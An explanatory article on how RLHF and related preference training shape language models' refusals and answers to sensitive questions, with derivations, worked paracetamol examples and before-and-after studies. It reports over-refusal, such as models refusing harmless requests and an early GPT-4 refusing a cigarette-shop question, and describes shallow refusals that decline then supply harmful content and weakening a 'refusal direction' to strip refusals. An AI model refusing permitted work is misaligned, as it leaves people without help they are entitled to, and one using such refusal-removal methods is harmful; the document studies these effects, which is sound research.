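# How reinforcement learning from human feedback changes a language model's refusals and its answers on sensitive topics, and how the changes are measured

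## How a text predictor is turned into an assistant that can refuse

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of its output. People compare several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the method from experiments with Atari games in 2017, through work on summarising text, to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. The leading chat models have used RLHF or a closely related method ever since.

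Chat models decline some requests and answer others, such as questions about medicines or suicide, in a particular way. A refusal is an answer that declines all or part of a request. How often a model refuses, and what it refuses, depends largely on the training that follows pretraining and only in part on the pretraining text.

### Pretraining

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage, the model works through a vast body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training drives down a quantity called the loss, which is small when the model gave the actual next token a high probability:

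$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A token that the model assigned probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it assigned probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The formula has no term for whether the text is true or safe to publish. Researchers call the model at the end of this stage a base model.

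A base model continues documents, so it follows a question with whatever tends to come next in similar text, which may not be an answer. In Lambert's example, a base model may follow "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy. *GPT-4*, OpenAI's web page announcing the model, says that the base model needs careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions".

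A base model might be given this prompt: "I took two 500 mg paracetamol tablets at noon and my back still hurts. How many more can I take today?" On the web, those sentences might open a forum thread, and the next post might give the right figure, a wrong one, or a story about someone else's back. The base model assigns some probability to each of these continuations. It handles a question about making poison the same way. If the surrounding text makes a recipe the likely continuation, the model produces one, because pretraining doesn't penalize it for doing so.

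A base model sometimes refuses a request because a refusal is the likely continuation of the text. The blog post *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and chat models refused 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports base-model refusal rates on harmful questions of 48% for Llama-3-8B, 35% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 16% for Mistral-7B.

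Base models can refuse harmful requests even without training on recent web text, which may contain many of ChatGPT's refusals. In the discussion beneath *Base LLMs refuse too*, an author of the post describes a test of Pythia 12B, a base model whose training text predates ChatGPT. The model refused 13% of harmful requests. When a preamble introduced the speaker as a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were incompetent. Whether a base model refuses therefore depends heavily on how the prompt is framed.

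Developers can also move safety training into the first stage, pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes base models pretrained with regular "safety reflection". It reports that the share of successful attacks on the base model fell from 9.9% to 2.9%, and to 1.0% in a second variant. Most of the evidence on refusals, however, concerns what happens after pretraining.

### Demonstrations

The second stage starts from the base model and tunes it on far less data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic three-step method, which OpenAI used to make InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

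The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, gathered demonstrations of good answers for some 13,000 prompts, and trained the base model GPT-3 to imitate them. For the paracetamol question a contractor might write:

> You can take up to six more, at most two at a time and at least four hours apart. The limit for most adults is eight tablets in 24 hours. This assumes you aren't also taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol. If you have liver disease, it's safest to ask a pharmacist first.

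The loss is the same next-token loss as before, but the data is different. Lambert explains that developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to produce answers rather than predict users' questions. Special tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. After enough examples, the model reliably follows that mark with an answer.

Each SFT example shows the model one good answer, token by token, but does not show which other answers would be worse. Teaching a model to follow instructions also does not necessarily teach it to refuse. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested several companies' officially released instruction-tuned models, and one of them, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful queries. The companies have not published their tuning data, so outsiders cannot tell which part of the tuning process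 explains the differences between the models.

### Ranked answers and the reward model

In the second step people compare answers instead of writing them. Ouyang and colleagues showed each contractor between four and nine answers to a prompt and asked for a ranking, over a set of 33,000 prompts. Suppose the tuned model gives four answers to the paracetamol question:

- A: the correct and complete answer above.
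- B: "I can't give medical advice. Please see a doctor."
- C: "Take as many as you need until the pain stops."
- D: two paragraphs on the history of paracetamol, with the right limit at the very end.

A contractor might rank them A, D, B, C. Four answers make six pairs, and each pair becomes a training example for the reward model. This is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score $r$. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the account of an early assistant from the AI company Anthropic, give the formula that links scores to choices:

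$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

The left side is the predicted probability that a rater prefers A to B. If the two scores are equal, it is 0.5. If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, it is 0.82. Training minimises $-\log P$ for the choices that raters made, so the loss for this pair is 0.20 if the rater chose A. It would have been 1.70 if the reward model had scored the two answers the other way round. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. This allowed Ouyang and colleagues to shift the scale so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

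The judgments behind the scores are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that their own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who supplied the data only about 63% of the time. A reward model therefore predicts roughly what an average rater would choose, and its scores reflect both the raters' own preferences and the instructions they were given.

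The instructions have varied a good deal. For InstructGPT, contractors put helpfulness to the user first during training, even when the user asked for something potentially harmful. Bai and colleagues' core dataset held 44,000 comparisons in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer, and 42,000 in which they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one. The reward model then learned to score the more harmful answers lower. By the time of GPT-4, OpenAI was instructing contractors to "reward refusals to certain classes of prompts" and to respond appropriately to sensitive questions about medicine or law, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

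If the guidelines required every question about doses to be referred to a doctor, raters would rank B above A for the paracetamol question. The same formula, fitted to the same four answers, would yield a reward model that favours declining.

### Reinforcement learning

In the third step, the SFT model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the SFT model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. People don't rate the answers in this step. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without any human labels.

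Both teams used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), where "policy" means the model being trained. PPO compares an answer's score with the score expected from the model on that prompt. It makes the tokens of better-than-expected answers more probable and those of worse-than-expected answers less probable, and it limits how much a single update can change the model.

Suppose the SFT model produces answers like A 40% of the time, like B 30%, like D 20% and like C 10%, and the reward model scores them 2.0, 0.5, 1.2 and −2.0. The expected score is about 1.0. Answers like A and D score above this average, so training makes them more common, though D only slightly. Answers like B and C, the refusal and the dangerous advice, become rarer. The update changes weights used for every prompt, so it also affects answers to questions that no rater saw.

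The score is not quite the whole reward. Bai and colleagues wrote the total as

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{PM}} - \lambda_{\text{KL}}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{policy}_0)$$

where $r_{\text{PM}}$ is the preference score and $\text{policy}_0$ is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the tuned model has drifted:

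$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{policy}}\left[\log \frac{\text{policy}(y \mid x)}{\text{policy}_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

For a prompt $x$, this is the average logarithm of the factor by which tuning has changed the probability of each answer $y$, taken over answers the tuned model writes. It is zero when tuning has not changed the probabilities.

The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment. It has seen only certain kinds of answer, and reinforcement learning often finds strange ones that score highly without being any better. The penalty's influence varies. Bai and colleagues set the weight $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ to 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 points. By the preference formula, a difference of 0.1 points moves an even choice to 52.5%. They suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.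 Ouyang and colleagues penalized divergence from the SFT model at each token. In their main models, they also added a third term that rewards predicting pretraining text well, because tuning had otherwise reduced performance on standard language tasks.

The three steps can vary. Bai and colleagues used no demonstrations. They started from a model trained, through context distillation, to behave as though sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant always came before the prompt.

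### Changes since 2022

Developers have since changed nearly every part of this recipe, and Lambert now treats RLHF as one member of a wider family, preference fine-tuning. AI judges supply many of the comparisons, at less than a cent each, while a human comparison costs a dollar or more. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier and AI labels more biased. Written specifications have partly replaced rater guidelines. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model uses a list of principles to revise its answers or choose between two of them. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that states how its models should behave, and trains its reasoning models to refer to written safety policies, a method it calls deliberative alignment. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, adjusts the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement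 learning on problems with checkable solutions has produced models that write out long reasoning before they answer, and some recipes of 2026 train ten or more specialist models and then distil them into one. Because training now involves so many steps, a current model's refusal can rarely be attributed to RLHF alone.

### Disallowed and sensitive requests

A disallowed request is one the developer's rules forbid the model to fulfil, and the standard example is a request for bomb-making instructions. A sensitive request is one the model may answer, but only in a certain manner. OpenAI's examples are medical advice and self-harm. The paracetamol question is sensitive, but asking how many tablets to put in a husband's dinner to kill him is disallowed. A harder case is a user who asks how many tablets would be fatal and hints at wanting to die. The rules may well forbid giving the number, but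 a curt refusal would still be a bad answer.

Training succeeds if the model refuses disallowed requests and answers sensitive ones well. These are separate achievements, so OpenAI reported separate figures for them when it released GPT-4. A model that refused everything would refuse every disallowed request but would also fail to answer the sensitive ones.

Over-refusal means refusing a request that the developer's own rules allow, so the same reply can be an over-refusal at one company and correct at another. In an example from the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, an early version of GPT-4 was asked where to find cheap cigarettes and replied that it could not help anyone obtain "illegal or harmful products". The later version warned about smoking and then listed tobacco shops and duty-free counters. OpenAI traced such undesired behaviour partly to gaps in its instructions to raters, and added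 a rule-based reward to correct it.

Models can also learn to refuse harmless requests from sources other than RLHF. SafeLM, a safety-trained model that *Beyond Safe Data* examines, refused to write about a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare on the grounds that the style was inappropriate, and refused to draft an advertisement for nappies on the grounds that the product was for children. The problem persists. In *RefusalBench*, a test that uses prompts from biological research, nine models each refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous requests, but their refusal rates for benign requests ranged from 3%, for Grok 4.20, to 91%, for Kimi K2.6.

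## Why preference training produces refusals: theory and evidence from inside the network

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trains a model to score highly with the reward model while staying close to the starting model. For any prompt, one distribution of answers best balances these two goals. This distribution has a formula, which can be used to calculate how much a given preference for refusals should raise the refusal rate, and how an error in the reward model should affect answers to harmless questions.

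### The best trade-off between reward and drift

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation in full. Write $\pi_0$ for the model before reinforcement learning, $\pi$ for the tuned model and $\lambda$ for the weight of the KL penalty. For a prompt $x$, training looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \right]$$

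Dividing by $-\lambda$ turns this into a quantity to minimise, and the reward then fits inside the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}} \right]$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator do not add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing each by their sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$, makes them a proper distribution:

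$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

The quantity to minimise is now $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimum is $\pi = \pi^*$.

The tuned probability of an answer is therefore its starting probability times $e$ raised to the power of its reward divided by the penalty weight, all divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Because $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt, only differences in reward between those answers matter.

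### A worked example

Suppose the starting model refuses 2% of the time when a user asks how many paracetamol tablets to put in a husband's dinner to kill him. Suppose also that every refusal earns the same score, every other answer earns the same lower score, and the gap between the two scores, divided by $\lambda$, is 6. Tuning then multiplies the odds of a refusal by $e^6 \approx 403$, raising them from 0.02/0.98, or about 0.020, to 8.2, which is a probability of 89%.

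Another user's dog has just eaten some paracetamol, and the user asks how many tablets would be dangerous. The question is harmless, but it shares most of its words with a question about poisoning. If the reward model wrongly gives refusal an advantage of 4, and the starting rate is again 2%, the odds of refusal rise by a factor of about 55 and the model refuses 53% of the time.

The outcome depends heavily on where the model starts:

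| Refusal rate before tuning | Advantage of 2 | Advantage of 4 | Advantage of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 29% |
| 2% | 13% | 53% | 89% |
| 20% | 65% | 93% | 99% |

Demonstrations that contain refusals can thus matter a good deal even if they leave the model refusing only occasionally, because preference training then multiplies the odds of refusal. It can multiply the odds of mistaken refusals too. If a model already refuses a fifth of questions about dangerous doses, a small error in the reward can make it refuse most of them.

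Direct preference optimisation aims at the same optimum, so the arithmetic above also describes its target. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for that optimum to express the reward as $\lambda \log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$ plus a term that is the same for all answers to the prompt. This term cancels in the formula for raters' choices, so the method needs no separate reward model.

### How close real training comes

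The penalty that Bai and colleagues used shows why these percentages are not forecasts. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, an advantage of 6 corresponds to a gap of only 0.006 points in the reward model's score. Under the preference formula, raters would choose the refusal 50.15% of the time, but at the exact optimum the model would refuse 89% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the general result that as the penalty approaches zero, the model concentrates on the highest-scoring answers that the starting model can produce.

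Practical algorithms stop well before that point. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO and its relatives optimise stand-ins for the objective. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, measured the shortfall on a safety task. They drew 10,000 answers per prompt from the chat model Zephyr-7B, scored them, and calculated the highest average reward that any method could reach at each level of KL. They then trained the model with PPO, with direct preference optimisation and with GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt. Even the best runs from a wide search of settings fell substantially below the limit at every level of KL tested, so some of the drift that training causes does not increase the reward.

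Developers can also limit drift by stopping training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites Gao and colleagues' finding that, for a given amount of drift, an explicit KL penalty raised the learned score but not the true reward.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that, at the optimum, the harm from an error in the reward model grows exponentially with the size of the error divided by $\lambda$, as happens to the dog owner in the example. This feature of the optimum probably does carry over to practice, at least in direction. Averaging several reward models cancels independent errors but not shared ones. If every reward model had learned from the same raters to favour refusal whenever a prompt mentions a dangerous dose, averaging would not help the dog owner.

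### New behaviour or reweighting

In the formula, an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence, so the tuned model approximates the updated belief. On this view, preference training changes how likely existing behaviours are but does not add new ones.

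That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a language model gives practically every string of tokens some probability above zero, so almost any change counts as reweighting in the formal sense. A more useful question is whether a behaviour was common enough before training to appear in the sampled answers. A model that refuses 2% of the time produces about one refusal in 50 samples, which reinforcement learning can reward, but at a rate of one in a billion, a refusal would in practice never be sampled. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas real training adjusts one set of weights for all prompts, and the formula makes no prediction for prompts outside the training set.

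Bai and colleagues offered a possible test of whether preference training only concentrates a model on things it already does. They plotted reward against the square root of the KL divergence during training, for models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found roughly straight lines. Their explanation is that when a model moves a short distance from its starting point, the KL divergence grows with the square of that distance while the reward grows in proportion to it. A straight line would then suggest that the model stays close to its starting point for most of training. They wondered whether training has only this concentrating effect while the model remains close, but they offered the idea as conjecture and allowed that the question might be ill-defined.

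Later theory supports the relation but makes it less useful as a test. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proved that the gain in reward cannot exceed a multiple of $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, provided that extreme scores are about as rare among the starting model's answers as under a bell curve. The limit comes from the spread of those scores, so a better algorithm cannot raise it. It applies to any tuned model, whether its answers are familiar or strange, so a curve that follows the limit cannot be used to distinguish the two cases.

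Monteiro Paes and colleagues replaced the bound with an exact result, showing that the gain at the optimum equals $\lambda$ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. In the worked example, the divergence of the tuned model from the starting model is 3.1 and the reverse is 2.1, so the gain is $5.2\lambda$. A direct calculation agrees, since refusals rise by 87 percentage points and each refusal is worth $6\lambda$, which gives $0.87 \times 6\lambda \approx 5.2\lambda$. The divergence of 3.1 is small compared with the values of up to 100 that Bai and colleagues reported. A model can therefore go from almost never refusing a prompt to almost always refusing it while its overall KL divergence stays low, so a low divergence does not mean that refusals have barely changed.

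Best-of-N sampling, which involves no training, provides better evidence for reweighting. The starting model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that this came close to the theoretical limit and did better than all three training methods, although it can only select answers that the starting model already writes. At the high end it needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt, so some of the selected behaviours were very rare in the starting model. Zephyr-7B had also already learned to follow instructions, so it is unclear how much of its ability to refuse came from pretraining.

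### The first words of an answer

The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token, so researchers can see where in the answer tuning has changed the model. At position $k$ they compare the two models' predictions for the next token, given the same prompt and the same answer so far:

$$D_k = \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big) \right]$$

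If all refusals earn the same score, tuning multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. If the first token also settles whether an answer is a refusal, tuning changes only the odds of that token. The tokens after "Sorry" stay as likely as they were before, and the whole divergence of 3.1 in the worked example falls on the first position.

Measurements on real models broadly fit this pattern. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared base models such as Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat versions. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) summarises the result as showing that most of the KL divergence falls on the first few tokens of the answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a reason that does not depend on equal scores. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, the base model already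 predicts the rest of it confidently, so training on those later tokens changes the weights only slightly, and most of the learning happens where the refusal starts. The argument covers both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation.

A refusal that depends on its opening words can be shallow. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that an answer that declines at first and then supplies the harmful material might still beat a plainly harmful answer in a paired comparison. A reward model trained on such comparisons could learn to reward the opening even when harmful material follows.

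Training does not always produce this pattern. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to reason about safety before it answers, using rewards that a program can check. On safety prompts, the tuned model diverged strongly from the base model throughout the reasoning and the final answer, while on general prompts it diverged very little. This shows a more extensive change to the text, but not necessarily better refusals, because a model can diverge from its base at every token and still give a poor answer.

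### A direction associated with refusal

Other researchers study a model's activations, the list of numbers it uses to represent a piece of text at each layer (2,048 numbers in one small model discussed below). They average the activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and the difference between the two averages is a candidate "refusal direction". To test it, they weaken or strengthen the model's activity along that direction and count refusals again. If the count changes, the direction plays some part in producing refusals.

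*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning only, and Meta's finished Instruct model. It tested each on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I am sorry". The base model refused 21% of the harmful prompts, the fine-tuned model 99% and the Instruct model 98%. None refused more than 1% of the harmless prompts. Supervised fine-tuning alone was enough to make the model refuse nearly all of these blatantly harmful prompts.

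The direction found in the base model had very little in common with those found in the two tuned models. The interventions gave a more uneven picture:

| Model tested | Source of the direction | Harmful prompts refused, before and after weakening | Harmless prompts refused after strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 21% → 17% | 59% |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 99% → 79% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned | Base | 99% → 99% | 85% |
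| Instruct | Instruct | 98% → 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | Fine-tuned | 98% → 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 98% → 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model, so Du and colleagues concluded that post-training changes this direction. They found similar results in Qwen and Gemma models. By contrast, a direction that separates true statements from false ones changed little during tuning. A classifier built on the base Llama model's activations was about as accurate on the tuned models' activations as one built on those models' own activations, with differences of less than four percentage points.

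Tuning may not create refusal from nothing. The base model's direction made the fine-tuned model refuse 85% of harmless prompts, and *Base LLMs refuse too* also found that a direction taken from a chat model can steer its base model. One reading is that the base model already has some of the machinery for refusing, and tuning makes harmful requests trigger it reliably. Tuning would then be adding a new connection to an existing behaviour, which doesn't fit neatly into either "new" or "reweighted".

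The comparison cannot isolate the effect of preference training either, because the fine-tuned model was not a stage on the way to Meta's Instruct model. It came from Tülu 3, a separate project that started from the same base. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, avoided this problem by using successive published versions of one small model, OLMo 2 1B: the base, the versions after supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and the final release. On 60 harmful prompts, the base model seldom refused, and weakening its candidate direction changed almost nothing. Every later version refused nearly all the prompts. A working refusal direction was present after supervised fine-tuning and stayed closely aligned with the final model's from then on. Weakening it removed many more refusals in the versions after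 preference optimisation than in the supervised fine-tuned version. Preference training may therefore have made refusal depend more on a direction that was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Labunets cautions that the stages also differed in their data and training history, so the comparison does not establish the effect of any single stage.

Models also decline when they lack knowledge. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether "I don't know" and "I can't help with that" share a mechanism. They built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. For example, a set might include a request for the phone number of someone who does not exist, a request for the number of a real private person, and a near-identical partner to each that the model should answer. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B,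 Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, plus a copy of each with further training in both kinds of refusal.

The two refusal directions were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, peaked at between 0.70 and 0.79 depending on the model. However, the overlap was uneven. When Son and colleagues trained a classifier to tell unsafe prompts from their safe partners, it was 80% to 86% accurate at telling unanswerable prompts from answerable ones. A classifier trained on the unanswerable and answerable prompts was only 58% to 63% accurate on the unsafe and safe ones, where guessing would give 50%. Differences between the two kinds of refusal appeared mainly in the later layers. Son and colleagues infer that the model first determines whether to refuse and then the reason for refusing.

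The overlap may matter for training. When Son and colleagues taught models safety refusals before knowledge refusals, the models lost much of their general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. The reverse order largely avoided this damage. Adjusting one kind of refusal may therefore change the other. A model's refusal to answer a medical question may also result from uncertainty, a safety rule or both.

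### From internal measurements to behaviour in use

These studies examined openly available models of at most nine billion parameters, mostly with prompts whose harmful purpose is obvious. Son and colleagues kept only the prompt sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended. This suits a study of mechanism but removes the borderline cases, where wrong refusals are most likely. A direction found from such clear-cut prompts therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model will refuse a legitimate request that resembles a harmful one, such as a question about poison from someone whose dog has swallowed it.

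Du and colleagues also scored refusals narrowly, by counting opening phrases. "I can't give medical advice" would count as a refusal, but a friendly paragraph that never gives the requested dose would not. A refusal direction doesn't measure the quality of a model's answers either. Two models could have nearly identical directions and refuse equally often, yet one might give a suicidal user a warm reply and a crisis line while the other gives a single cold sentence.

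A deployed product also has parts that these methods do not examine. A system prompt can change what the model declines, and a separate classifier can block a request before the model responds. To learn what users receive, researchers have to collect and judge complete answers from the deployed product.

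## Comparing one model before and after preference training

Testing the same pretrained model before and after tuning comes closest to isolating the effect of tuning. Both versions have learned from the same pretraining text, so any difference in their answers must come from the later training or from how the testers ran them. OpenAI's best-known figure for GPT-4, an 82% fall in responses to disallowed requests, comes from comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, a different pretrained model, rather than with GPT-4 before tuning.

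Some developers also release checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved after each stage of training. If $R$ is the rate of some behaviour, such as giving harmful help, checkpoints let researchers split the total change into parts:

$$R_{\text{final}} - R_{\text{base}} = (R_{\text{SFT}} - R_{\text{base}}) + (R_{\text{pref}} - R_{\text{SFT}}) + (R_{\text{final}} - R_{\text{pref}})$$

Here $R_{\text{pref}}$ is the rate after preference fine-tuning, and the last bracket is the change from any further reinforcement learning. The change from base to SFT comes from training on demonstrations, not preferences, so a study that reports only the left-hand side can wrongly attribute that change to RLHF.

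### The first comparisons, in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues compared the toxicity of GPT-3 and InstructGPT using RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for a model to continue. They drew heavily on the more toxic openings. An automated scorer called Perspective graded the continuations, and contractors also rated the continuations of 1,729 prompts. When both models were instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two models were about equally toxic. When both were instructed to write toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

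So the tuning seems to have made the model better at following instructions, whatever they were. This is roughly what one would expect, because the contractors put helpfulness first during training. Of the three models, the one with only supervised fine-tuning was the least toxic. But the raters liked its outputs least and thought they followed least well from the prompt. The team suspected that it was writing very short or degenerate text, and a model can score well on toxicity by writing very little.

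The same study contains an early measurement of declining to answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular falsehoods, the researchers tried a prompt that told the model to reply "I have no comment" when it was unsure. InstructGPT tended to give this reply instead of stating a falsehood, and GPT-3 was worse at doing so. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source. But it hedged too much. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims.

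Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic measured how well language models resist people trying to provoke harmful answers (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). They collected 38,961 attacks on four types of model: a plain language model; the same kind of model with a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless; a version with rejection sampling (the model writes several answers and a preference score decides which to show); and a model trained with RLHF. Each type came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Larger RLHF models were harder to attack, but size made no clear difference for the other three types.

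We can't tell from a flat trend whether a type was easy or hard to attack. But the result suggests that the effect of RLHF depends on the size of the model. The rest of the evidence may therefore not apply to larger models, because nearly all the before-and-after comparisons available to outsiders use models of ten billion parameters or fewer.

### GPT-4 with and without its tuning

OpenAI published a few measurements comparing GPT-4's base model with the finished one. The two did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* concludes that the model's ability in exams comes mainly from pretraining. Du and colleagues found supporting evidence inside smaller models. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on a false statement, such as one placing Seattle in France, while replacing parts of its internal activity with activity from a true statement. If a replacement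 changed the model's verdict from false to true, they inferred that the location held the relevant knowledge. Maps of these locations before and after tuning were almost identical, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher on every dataset. The base model's representations of facts still worked after tuning, although the tuned models had also developed new ones.

By contrast, GPT-4 became far better after RLHF at choosing the true statement in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Its base model had been only slightly better than GPT-3.5. Asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, for example, the finished model chooses "yes" rather than the proverb. OpenAI tested the base model both with and without five worked examples in the prompt, so misunderstanding the task is less likely to explain its low score. However, OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA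 questions, so some of the gain could come from training on the test questions.

GPT-4's gain on TruthfulQA does not generalise to other models. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) gave all 817 TruthfulQA questions to several models before and after tuning, and accuracy fell by an average of 25% across the models and two training algorithms. Most of the fall came at the supervised stage. The models got better at identifying ethically wrong actions, but they also leaked more private information, mostly because of the preference stage. RLHF therefore has no single effect on truthfulness. GPT-4 and these models learned from different demonstrations and comparisons, and the content of that data is the most likely reason their scores moved in opposite directions.

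OpenAI also measured calibration, that is, whether a model that gives an answer a probability of 80% is right about 80% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by the model's confidence and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. If a model gives 100 answers a probability of 0.8 each and 70 of them are right, that bin has a gap of 0.1. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, the base GPT-4 had an error of 0.007. After tuning with PPO the error was 0.074. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy had grown from under one percentage point to more than seven.

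The arithmetic of preference training suggests one way this could happen. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and these match how often each is right. If the reward model favours the likelier answer by 2 (the gap in reward divided by the penalty weight), training multiplies that answer's odds by 7.4 and raises its probability to 92%, though it is still right only 60% of the time. The published figures don't show whether this happened to GPT-4. Du and colleagues examined "entropy neurons", which help regulate how widely a model spreads its predictions, as a possible cause of the change in confidence, but found them much the same before and after tuning.

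The pattern recurs in a model that outsiders can inspect. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) followed a Llama 3.1 8B model through the stages of Tülu, an open training recipe that predates Olmo 3, and found it significantly overconfident after direct preference optimisation. A further round of fine-tuning reduced the error, so the damage is not permanent. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that tuning still harms calibration, though for this it cites OpenAI's GPT-4 result rather than a new measurement. It adds two plausible causes. One is the chat format, since tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. The other is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a blind guess is the better policy. Counting refusals would not detect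 this overconfidence, which could mislead someone asking about a drug dose.

### Base models in a chat format

Using a base model as the "before" in a comparison is awkward because it has not been tuned on the markers that show where a user's turn begins and ends. The tester must choose a format for the questions, and that choice affects the result.

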